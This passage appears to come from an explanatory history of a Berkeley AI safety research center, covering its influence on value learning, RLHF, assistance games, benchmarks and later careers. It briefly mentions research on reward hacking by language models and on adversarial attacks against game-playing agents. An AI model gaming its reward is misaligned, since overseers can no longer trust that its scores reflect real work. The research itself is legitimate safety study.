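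*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also describes value learning, the category it puts the center in, as absorbed into mainstream machine learning. It supports this with its numbers for RLHF. These show that learning from human preferences became ordinary, but not that developers adopted machines that are uncertain about their objectives and ask before acting. Training a language model to raise a reward model's score is closer to the fixed objective that Russell criticized than to an assistance game.

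The center's influence on research is easier to document. The cooking game and its recordings of human players became a common test for agents that work with people, and the attacks on simulated athletes led to the attacks on Go programs. Ideas with a formal side also appear in later research. Recent work on reward hacking in language models cites inverse reward design, attainable utility preservation has a 2026 successor, and assistance games now have versions for Minecraft and chat assistants. Other groups could use the tools from the experiments immediately, but researchers, several of them from Berkeley, took years to apply the definitions from the formal work to large systems.

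Researchers also took the work to other institutions. According to Russell's 2022 report, Shah went to DeepMind as a research scientist and Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* noted that Dragan was leading an alignment team at DeepMind. The DeepMind appointments show that a leading laboratory valued researchers who had done both proofs and experiments at the center, but not which of those methods, if either, changed how the laboratory trains its models.
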